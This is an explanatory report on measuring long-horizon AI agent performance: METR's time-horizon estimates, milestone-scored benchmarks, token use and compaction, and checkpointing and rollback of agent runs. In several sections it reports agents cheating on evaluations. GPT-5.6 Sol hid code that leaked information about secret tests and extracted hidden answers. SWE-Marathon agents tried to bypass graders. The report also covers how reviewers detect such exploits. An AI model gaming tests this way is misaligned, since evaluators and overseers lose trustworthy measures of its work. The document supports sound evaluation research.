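When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the other 26.

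To locate the 50% point, an evaluator needs tasks on which the agent succeeds more than half the time and longer ones on which it succeeds less than half the time. If the agent in the worked fit had passed 20 of its 30 runs at four hours and 20 of 30 at 16 hours, the suite would contain no length at which it mostly failed. The fitting program would still return a horizon by extending the line beyond the longest task, but a few lucky runs or one wrong time estimate could shift the answer by many hours. The enlarged suite reduced this problem for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

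METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

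### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or over 270 hours

Cheating, as well as the size of the suite, made it difficult for METR (2026) to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The agent cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

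METR looks for cheating after the runs finish. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. They need a record of the agent's actions because a cheated result can pass the automatic test as easily as an honest one. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole evaluation covers about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. An exploit that nobody flags still counts as a success, so the horizon depends on how well METR detects cheating as well as on how it scores the cases it finds.

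The standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. To see how other rules would change the worked fit, suppose reviewers discover that 8 of the agent's 20 failures at four hours, and 12 of its 27 at 16 hours, were runs that had passed the tests by cheating. Counting the cheating runs as successes raises the success rate from 33% to 60% at four hours and from 10% to 50% at 16 hours. Discarding them leaves 10 successes in 22 runs at four hours and 3 in 18 at 16 hours. Refitting the curve gives the values in the middle column, next to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

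| Treatment of cheating runs | Worked fit | GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 2 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 2.7 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | 11.6 hours | over 270 hours |

In the example, changing the score of one run in six multiplies the 50% horizon by almost six. All the changes are on long tasks, so they raise the right-hand end of the curve and make it much flatter, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to a much longer task length. The 80% horizon falls from 32 minutes to 29, even though the agent has gained 20 successes and no score on a short task has changed. The January note warned about this effect.

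The change was even greater for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as success moved the 50% point far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the fit had essentially no upper bound.

The rules also measure different things. A company that wants honest work should count a cheating run as a failure, because it did not get what it asked for. But an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly, so the standard rule may understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with several hours of engineering when it may only have found an answer that someone had left accessible. Discarding cheating runs would be fair if the agent cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't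 solve. Nobody has shown this, and an agent may well be more likely to look for an exploit when it is stuck.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It says the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different horizon from the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure is close to the one for Claude Opus 4.6 and below the one for Claude Mythos. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

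GPT-5.4 may have been a milder case earlier in the year. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives it a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the gamed runs included. If those numbers are right, the scoring rule changed the result by a factor of about two, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Clean tasks and real work

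METR accepts the most common objection, that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Real jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and results that no program can score. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The January note gives another reason to expect inflated scores. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they train heavily on such tasks. To avoid this bias, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training environments.

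Some developers now publish comparable data from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the success rate was only 11 percentage points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, whereas a constant hazard would have reduced it from 46% to 21%. The type of work seems to matter at least as much as its length, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

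In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. A curve of METR's form drawn through the midpoints of OpenAI's two October ranges also gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Two points are far too few for a proper fit, but they suggest that the 80% horizon is so low largely because agents often fail at short real tasks.

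Naam calculates that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR. He acknowledges that a specialist may do a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. If the companies' estimates assume a specialist, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four, which would still be a serious overstatement.

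Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models fell short when Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six of them real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. An employer's standard is stricter than an automatic test, so this result doesn't contradict METR's measurements, but it limits what anyone can infer from them about how well a model would do a job.

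### Other domains and other clocks

Horizons also vary widely between fields. In a follow-up study, METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable guide to hours of work. The note's author says he still doesn't know why. METR responds to the variation between fields by restricting its claim, so that a horizon for software tasks applies only to software tasks.

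The human times depend on conventions. Top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would make the task times about 25% longer. METR leaves out failed human attempts, often because people failed for irrelevant reasons, but a failure after six hours might also mean that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounting for the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

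### What the trend supports

The rate of improvement is much less sensitive to these choices. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's January note likewise treats the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, as the paper's main result, and the exact horizon of any one model as less important. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even fairly large timing errors have little effect on a slope fitted across all of them.

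But equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly became harder for the AI systems as human time rose from about two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots of how task difficulty varies with human time alongside the horizons, especially as longer tasks enter the suite.

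The evidence that progress has recently accelerated is also weaker than the evidence for the long-run trend. On the enlarged suite, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019 (using older estimates for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older suite gave 165 and 109 days for the two later periods. Recent models' horizons depend most on the longest tasks, for which most of METR's human times are estimates. According to the January note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Only METR has the data to check this.

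## Benchmarks that score progress during a long run

METR counts each run as a success or a failure, so an agent that completes four of the migration's five stages gets the same result as one that never connects to the database. Some benchmarks published in 2026 also give credit for milestones, and one scores them every half hour while the agent is working. An evaluator can use these scores to see how far a run got and whether it was still advancing when it ended. But the scores are only as good as the milestones, and it is easy to choose milestones that make an agent look better than it is.

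### How milestones become a score

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, describe 46 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. When a run ends, a grading program inspects the files, outputs and services that the agent has left behind. It gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1, and the reward for the task is the weighted average

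R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ.

The weights wₖ are equal by default, but the final goal can count for more. Some checks are pass-or-fail, such as whether a service responds at the right address. Others give partial credit, with the score falling towards zero as a reproduced measurement moves away from the reference value. In games and repeated audits, the score can be the share of levels or rounds the agent completes, so one lucky win adds little to it.

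Suppose the evaluator of the migration gives the final test a weight of two and each of the four earlier milestones a weight of one. The schema passes, 90% of the customer records arrive, the API passes, half of the client programs work, and the final test fails. The reward is (1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 6, or 0.57. With equal weights, the same database would score 0.68, and neither number is the percentage of the work completed.

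Each milestone also needs an acceptance condition that an agent can't satisfy by guessing. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the checks visible to the agent mostly cover file formats and a few simple examples, and carry little weight. Most of the reward depends on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or added noise. A reference solution has to score 1.0 on all of them, which proves that the task is possible.

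An agent can pass a milestone and damage something else on the way. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of fixing a program that queries a database once for every record when a single query would do. The agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the test suite. An agent that found the cause and cut the queries, but corrupted the data and failed the tests, would still score 0.60.

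In a weighted sum, progress can make up for damage. If the agent must never break a certain rule, such as keeping the backup until the migration is finished, the evaluator can make the rule a gate, so that any breach sets the whole score to zero. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for four web applications that agents have to build. Ordinary tests check each application's behaviour, another AI agent tries out its interface, and the reward is the lower of the two scores, so good results on one cannot make up for a failure on the other.

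### What a pass mark hides

Li and colleagues gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of the 46 tasks and counted a task as solved if its reward reached 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs met that threshold. Another 241 scored below 0.05, and the remaining 491 made partial progress that pass/fail scoring would have counted as failure. Grok 4.5 solved the most tasks, 13 of 46 (28.3%).

When passing requires a perfect score, ten of the models pass no tasks and can't be ranked by pass rate. The average reward still separates some of them. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both solved no tasks even at the 0.95 mark, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and came close five times, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10.

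The length of these runs would have been a poor measure of progress. They lasted 88.9 minutes on average, almost the whole time limit, and nearly every model ran for about an hour and a half. Grok 4.5 was an exception, averaging 75 minutes. GLM 5.1 used all its time and solved two tasks.

The partial scores also help explain how runs ended. Of 660 unsolved runs, the agent was still working in 518 when time ran out. Most of these were not close to finishing, since their average reward was between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In another 124, the agent stopped by itself. Fourteen of those had a reward of at least 0.75, and seven models stopped on the same legal task at 0.80 to 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. An agent that stops with a score that high needs to check its work better before it declares itself finished, but more checking might make things worse for one that times out at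 0.10.

### Two ten-hour runs with the same score

Suppose two agents each spend ten hours on the migration, which the evaluator has divided into ten equally weighted milestones. Both finish with six. Agent A passes one every ten minutes for the first hour and none afterwards. Agent B passes one every 100 minutes and reaches the sixth just as time runs out.

Runs A and B have the same length and final score, but hourly scoring would show how their progress differed. With a one-hour limit, A would have scored 0.6 and B nothing. With a longer limit, B would probably score higher. At the same pace, B would reach the last four milestones in another six hours and 40 minutes. A made no progress in its last nine hours, which give no reason to expect a seventh milestone.

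Either forecast could be wrong. B may slow down if the remaining milestones are harder. A may have spent nine hours on one large milestone with no check partway through, in which case its score stayed flat because of how the evaluator divided the task. A's log would show whether it was making progress or stuck.

Averaging the score over the whole run doesn't solve the problem. A would average 0.57 and B 0.25, because the average favours early progress. That might suit a company that wants quick results, but it hides that only B was still advancing. A third agent might pass eight milestones by the sixth hour, then break two of them and also finish on 0.6. The company would have done better to stop that agent earlier.

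In October, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reported runs scored this way in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. They repaired the original tasks, added 31 more, raised the time limit to three hours and ran the grader every 30 minutes. The paper calls these scoring points "checkpoints", but an agent can't restart from them. Across 1,145 runs by 15 models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average reward of 0.69 and 37 of the 77 tasks solved. GPT-5.6 Sol followed, with an average reward of 0.67 and 32 tasks solved.

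Some models resembled agent A and others agent B. GPT-6 Astra's progress curve shows 36 solves, 34 of them in the first hour. On the original tasks and one addition of the same kind, its average reward rose only from 0.53 after one hour to 0.56 after three, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took a median of 121 minutes on the tasks it solved. It ranked fourth after three hours but would have ranked ninth if scored after one hour.

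Hunyuan hy4 was late mainly because its steps were slow. They averaged 141 seconds, compared with 23 for MiniMax M3, and most of a run could be spent waiting for the model to respond. But hy4 needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a median of 58 per solved task against 68. Evaluators should therefore plot progress against both steps and clock time, because faster hardware could speed up a slow model but would do little for one that needs 200 steps.

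Li and colleagues also found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their own score at 30 or 60 minutes. These runs were concentrated in games and puzzles, where a later move can undo an earlier success.

### What a larger time budget shows

In the October runs, more time did lead to more success. The average reward rose from 0.29 at 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of the 189 solves on the progress curves, 42% came after the first hour and 21% after the second.

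These figures compare each run with an earlier point in the same run, so the model, task and harness stay the same. They show that agents can turn extra hours into verified results, and that a one-hour limit would have understated what some of them could do. A long run counts as evidence of capability here because a grader confirmed what the agent added in the later hours.

The average reward is better evidence of this than the number of solved tasks. Li and colleagues count a task as solved once its reward reaches 0.95, even if the agent later breaks it, so the number of solved tasks can never fall. The average reward could have fallen, but it rose. The gains were uneven, and in one comparison only 267 of 693 runs gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour.

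The harness also contributed to the gains. When an agent claimed to be finished, the harness ran the grader and, if the task wasn't solved, resumed the run. GPT-6 Astra made its first such claim after a median of seven minutes, and it averaged 24 claims per unsolved task. Across all the models, 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed. If the harness had accepted the first claim, many runs would have ended within minutes, and some of the later successes would probably not have happened. A company that gives an agent a new job has no hidden grader to reject unfinished work, so it may gain less from a longer time limit.

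Comparing the benchmark's two versions would be a worse way to measure the effect of time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 46 tasks in 90 minutes on the original version, and 14 of 47 in three hours on nearly the same set in version 2.0. But Li and colleagues had also repaired faulty tasks and changed the harness, and the model's average token use had risen from 4.3 million to 33.5 million per task across the larger suite. It is therefore unclear from the two totals how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

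Late solves were expensive too. Li and colleagues estimate that the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending and 21% of solves, or about $708 per solve, compared with $90 in the first hour. The agents resend their growing history to the model at every step, and the estimate ignores any discount for this repeated text, so the real gap may be smaller. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved.

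### Making the task longer

Another way to study long tasks is to add more of the same kind of work. Wang, Bai and colleagues do this in HORIZON, the benchmark they built around the intrinsic horizon, H\*. They lengthen some tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as extra permission checks or database filters, and others by joining several independent jobs into one, which also requires the agent to keep track of them all. They collected over 3,100 runs on the benchmark, which has more than 700 tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

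With GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, success stayed fairly level or fell gradually over the first few additions, then dropped sharply. Agents broke down at different lengths in different settings. The drop came early on websites and later in operating systems and databases, while agents controlling simulated robots had trouble with even small additions.

If the success rate per stage were constant, overall success would fall most steeply at the start. A plateau followed by a drop therefore suggests that something besides length changes as the task grows. The added steps may be harder, or the agent's earlier work may be causing later failures. HORIZON's curves show only the success rate on the whole extended task, so they can't be used to calculate a horizon residual. They also come from 2025 models, and newer ones may fail much later or at different points.

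Khanal and colleagues compared separate tasks of different lengths. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two harnesses, and completed 23,392 runs. Here are the averages for the simpler harness:

| Time a person needs | Full success | Partial score, software | Partial score, web research | Partial score, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
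| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The rate of full success falls at first as tasks get longer, then levels off. This average is misleading, because partial scores fall sharply with length on software tasks but hardly change on document tasks. Khanal and colleagues explain that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because models read faster than people. A software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. METR measures length by human time, so it would count the two tasks as equally long, but the agent has about three times as many chances to go wrong on the software task.

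Khanal and colleagues also claim that reliability falls faster than constant risk would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat the 30-minute to two-hour tasks as four times longer, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%. The actual rate was 22.2%. But the shortest tasks take a person at most five minutes and the longer ones take at least 30, so the ratio in human time is at least six. That ratio predicts 19% or less, slightly below the actual rate. The evidence for faster decline therefore depends on how they measure task length.

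They also found that, for the four strongest models, outcomes varied about 2.4 to 2.6 times as much on long tasks as on short ones. They interpret this as a sign of capability, but most of the increase follows from lower success rates on the long tasks. If a model passes with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which alone multiplies the variance by 2.4.

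The second harness let the model keep notes during the run. It didn't improve any of the ten models' partial scores on long tasks, and it lowered most of them. Writing notes uses up steps, and Khanal and colleagues stopped every run after at most 70 steps, so the result might differ with a higher limit.

### More tokens, fewer passes

Desai and colleagues chose much larger jobs for SWE-Marathon, including writing a C compiler, porting Kubernetes (a system for managing software across many machines) to another programming language, and building a working copy of Slack. They estimate that each of the 20 tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Agents get two to ten hours. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs, and no combination had a pass rate above 30%.

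SWE-Marathon's graders are very detailed, but the result is all or nothing. The Kubernetes task has about 3,600 tests, and an agent that fails to meet the required standard gets no credit for the tests it passes. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents can't yet finish this kind of work reliably, but its headline scores don't show how close they come.

Token count was an especially poor measure of the work done in a run. The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the longest used 877 million, but the models wrote only about 0.5% of the total. Most of the rest was instructions and old tool outputs that the harness sent back to the model at each step. With GPT-5.5, the median run used 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another. A run of five million tokens could therefore be a long job or a shorter one in which the harness kept resending the same text.

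Desai and colleagues also ranked the runs within each task by token use, which removes most of the effect of task difficulty. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. On one machine-learning task, successful runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones, while on a biology task the two groups used nearly the same number. Some of the longest runs were stuck, and one agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

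In compaction, the harness replaces a long working history with a summary. Among the scored runs in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, none of the 71 with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it. If the 71 runs had been independent and each had an 8.9% chance of passing, all 71 would fail about once in 750 attempts. The association is probably real, although several of the runs shared tasks and models.

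Compaction may not have caused the failures. Suppose an agent solves its easy tasks before its history fills the context window, and never solves the hard ones whatever the harness does. Every run with compaction would then fail, even if the summaries were perfect. Runs that succeed early never need a summary, so the comparison counts them all in the group without compaction. Three of the seven models in Terminus 2 also had context windows of only about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, so their runs would need compaction sooner than those of the other four, which had windows of a million. If those three models were also weaker, compaction would look harmful for that reason alone.

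Bad summaries may still be part of the explanation, since an agent that loses a test result or a user's instruction will probably do worse. To test this, an evaluator would have to take runs when the context window fills and continue each one in different ways, for example with a summary and with the full history in a larger window. Desai and colleagues did not assign compaction this way, so their 0% describes only the runs that needed compaction.

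### A year of simulated business

Some benchmarks instead simulate a longer period. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each to run online shops for a simulated year. The agents find suppliers, negotiate prices, ship orders and handle returns. The score is the money they have at the end, so there is no final task to complete.

An agent can skip to the next morning with a single tool call, so a simulated day may involve a lot of work or none. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the simulated year in 432 turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. GPT-5.6 Sol ended with an average of about 1.43 million yuan, and four models went bankrupt in some runs. Knowing only that an agent operated a business for a year therefore gives almost no indication of how well it did.

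More simulated experience didn't necessarily make the agents better. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier and found that 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview showed the strongest improvement, but it comes from the team that built the benchmark, so an independent test of that result would be useful.

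Most models lost money over the 500 simulated days of CEO-Bench, and a simple fixed rule beat nearly all of them. Such a rule can keep making decisions for 500 days as easily as a model can, so an agent needs no skill to last that long. Comparing the agent's final balance with the rule's is a much better test of skill.

### Credit for the easy part

Partial credit can make an agent look much more useful than it is. Suppose writing a valid schema is easy and earns one fifth of a migration's score. One agent writes a valid schema for each of 100 companies but moves no records. Another completes 20 migrations and makes no progress on the other 80. Both average 0.20, but only the second has produced any working databases.

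This makes it hard to interpret one of the main results of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 30 of its tasks, the agent must work out the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples and write its own version. The average score was 0.22 with all-or-nothing scoring and 0.65 with partial credit awarded over six stages. Li and colleagues conclude that hours of useful progress count as total failure under the stricter score. That is true of an agent that has reproduced nearly all of the program, but the size of the gap depends on how easily an agent can reach the lower stages. Over the whole benchmark, agents had earned about two thirds of their final average reward after 30 minutes, a sixth of the time available. This may be because they work fast or because the early credit is easy to get.

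Khanal and colleagues put the simplest subtasks first, so that the score reflects the order in which an agent is likely to progress. This makes low scores more informative, but it may also make the step from 0.8 to 1.0 much harder than the step from 0 to 0.2. An evaluator should report the full-completion rate alongside the average score, and also publish the score of an agent that does only the obvious first steps. A score of 0.5 is not very impressive if that agent gets 0.4.

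### Failing before the real test

A milestone can also show that a run never tested what the evaluator intended. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a security task to measure whether an agent can remember a value and use it later. The agent must find the value on a network, carry out two, eight or 20 other actions, and then use the value to gain access. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five of 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15, which seems to show that Flash has a poor memory.

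But Flash found the value in only six runs, and succeeded in five of those. So nine of its ten failures happened before it had anything to remember. In one of those nine, it kept trying to log in to a server when it should have been looking at the web services.

Shao and colleagues then tested this explanation on 92 new versions of the task. In each, one run received a message explaining which services were websites and which was the login server, and another received an irrelevant message of the same length. The useful message did not reveal the value or where to find it. Excluding crashed runs left 87 pairs. The agent found the value in 95.4% of the runs with the useful message and 65.5% of the others. Final success rose by the same amount, from 64.4% to 94.3%. Since the two runs in each pair differed only in the message, this is good evidence that Flash's difficulty was finding the value.

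When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the message had the opposite effect, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. A diagnosis that is correct for one model can be wrong for its successor, so evaluators have to repeat this kind of test whenever the model changes.

The same problem occurs outside security. In Khanal and colleagues' study, GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. Those runs lower its score on long tasks, but they are weak evidence of whether it can keep a long job going. Desai and colleagues examined the causes of 746 failed runs and found that 141 had crashed before the agent took a step.

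### When the checker is wrong

All of these scores are accurate only if the checker is right. In the audit that Peng and colleagues cite, a second judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written checks and 32.4% of those from inherited tests. If these were the error rates, and errors were independent, all ten verdicts on a ten-milestone task would be right 87% of the time with hand-written checks and 2% of the time with inherited tests. The real error rates may be lower, since the second judge may sometimes have been wrong.

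With partial credit, one faulty check among ten equal milestones changes the score by a tenth, but under all-or-nothing scoring it can fail a perfect solution. Desai and colleagues guard against this by requiring that a human-written solution passes every task and that an agent that does nothing fails. These requirements rule out impossible and trivial tasks, but a test can still reject a valid solution because it differs from the reference, like the alternative table for customer addresses in the migration.

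A checker can also accept work it should reject, and long runs give agents more time to look for this weakness. In SWE-Marathon, agents submitted an attempt to bypass the grader in 10.2% of runs. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The defences caught all 132 identified attempts, but Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would miss an exploit that leaves no trace.

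Scoring an agent repeatedly during a run also risks exposing the answers, because the grader works in the agent's environment before the agent has finished. When Li and colleagues introduced half-hourly scoring, they found old grading files and hidden test data that could carry over from one phase of a run to the next. An agent that found them could copy the answers and raise its score without doing the work. Li and colleagues now separate the grader from the agent's processes, delete the grading files before the agent resumes, and check the records of successful runs for any access to hidden material.

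## Recording, restoring and branching the state of a run

Test data left behind by an earlier phase can change what an agent does next, even if the final score looks normal. To know what the agent was working from, an evaluator has to save the state of the run and record where that state came from. A company can use the saved state to resume a migration after a crash. An evaluator can also start several attempts from the same saved state and keep the best, which can greatly raise the success rate without any change to the model.

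### What a checkpoint has to contain

A checkpoint taken just after the migration's storage stage has to capture the scripts the agent has edited, the test copy of the database running in the background, the results of earlier commands in the model's context, and the new tables in the company's real database.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare what developers' existing tools can recover in their paper on *Belayer*, a system that rescues agents' training runs after crashes. A log of the conversation recovers the context but not the files. Git, the usual tool for tracking code versions, recovers committed code but not installed packages or running programs. A copy of the disk leaves out the memory of running programs, and a dump of that memory leaves out the disk.

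The saved parts of a run's state must all come from the same moment. If the context is newer than the database, the agent will rely on tables that don't exist, and if it is older, the agent may move the same customers a second time.

Belayer avoids this by taking checkpoints between actions. It freezes every process in the container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), saves the disk changes and the memory, and links both to the matching context. It marks the checkpoint as ready only if all these steps succeed, and otherwise keeps the previous one.

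A model can also issue several commands in a single turn. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for retrying failed coding runs, saves the state only after the whole turn. Halfway through a turn, the model has already issued the remaining commands, so there is no context from which it could sensibly choose the next one.

Nobody can freeze an outside service in this way, so Planarian, the state manager built by Guo and colleagues, waits for open requests to finish, blocks new ones, and records its position in the list of requests it has sent to the service. This gives a consistent snapshot only if nobody else changes the data the agent can see or edit. That is true of a private test database but not of a live one, where customers change their own records all day.

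### What a lineage record has to contain

For each saved state of the migration, an evaluator would want the lineage record to contain the following:

| Field | Example from the migration |
|---|---|
| Parent state | The checkpoint taken after the schema stage |
| Content digest | A short code computed from the saved files and data |
| Model and harness version | Which model chose the actions, and with which tools and prompts |
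| Action taken | The script that filled the new tables |
| Budget used | Tokens, time and attempts so far, including failed ones |
| Human edits | An engineer corrected a column type by hand |
| Discarded branches | Two earlier attempts at the storage stage that failed |

In practice, any change to the contents produces a different digest, so an evaluator can compare digests to confirm that two runs started from identical data. Matching digests don't show that the data are correct. If the schema stage chose the wrong column type, every exact copy will have the same error.

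Existing systems keep parts of this record. Each entry in Planarian names the checkpoint, its parent and its branch, describes the state, and lists what happened in earlier continuations from it. Each entry is also marked as committed, pending or discarded. Guo and colleagues' published example has no separate field for the model version, the budget or human edits. These fields aren't necessary for undoing a mistake, but an evaluator needs them because an engineer's correction could be the reason the API stage passed.

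### Restoring, replaying and paying twice

Restoring means loading a checkpoint and continuing from it. Replaying means returning to an earlier state and repeating the recorded actions. Branching means starting two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, each with its own copy of the state.

Replaying an action is safe when the action is idempotent, meaning that performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a customer's country to France twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding a ten-euro credit twice gives the customer twenty euros.

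Suppose the agent pays a supplier 5,000 euros for extra storage, and the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through, so replaying the action could pay the supplier twice, and skipping it could leave the bill unpaid. The agent needs to check the payment's status with the payment service. Many services also accept a unique reference with each request and ignore repeats with the same reference, which makes the payment safe to retry.

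Zhou and colleagues face the same uncertainty whenever a crash interrupts a command. They discard the damaged container, restore the last ready checkpoint, and let the model choose its next actions afresh. This works because Belayer's containers cannot change anything outside themselves, so a fresh container has no trace of the interrupted command. It would not work for the payment, because the supplier's bank would still have a record of it.

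The recovery test stopped a container at 600 random times while the container ran three short scripted sequences of actions. Seven of the stops came too late to interrupt anything. In the other 593 trials, the final files and memory matched those of an undisturbed run, although 63 of these trials had to start again because no checkpoint was ready. If the trials were independent, 593 successes put the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to these three sequences, and the test did not measure whether a model would make good choices after a restart.

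An agent can also mistake a crash for part of the task. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an artificial out-of-memory error appeared among the ordinary test results. The model took it for a fault in the program it was repairing and changed its approach without finding the real bug. An evaluator who saw only the final score would have blamed the agent for a mistake that the machine caused.

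### Undoing an action and compensating for it

Restoring an isolated container is close to a true undo, because nobody outside has seen the changes. An agent can't restore a supplier's bank account, so it has to compensate with a new action that reverses the effect of the old one. If the agent paid 5,000 euros for storage, a refund returns the money, but the supplier may already have provided the storage, and both transactions stay on the statement.

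Planarian can reverse changes to databases. Before a change, it saves the old values of the rows concerned. It then makes the change and records the affected rows. These three steps form one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. To roll back, Planarian works through the changes in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting added rows. It rejects any request it can't reverse. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for databases.

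Even restoring a saved row can go wrong on a live system. Suppose the agent changes a customer's address, and the customer then corrects it herself. Restoring the row would also erase her correction. If the company had already posted a parcel to the wrong address, no change to the database would bring it back.

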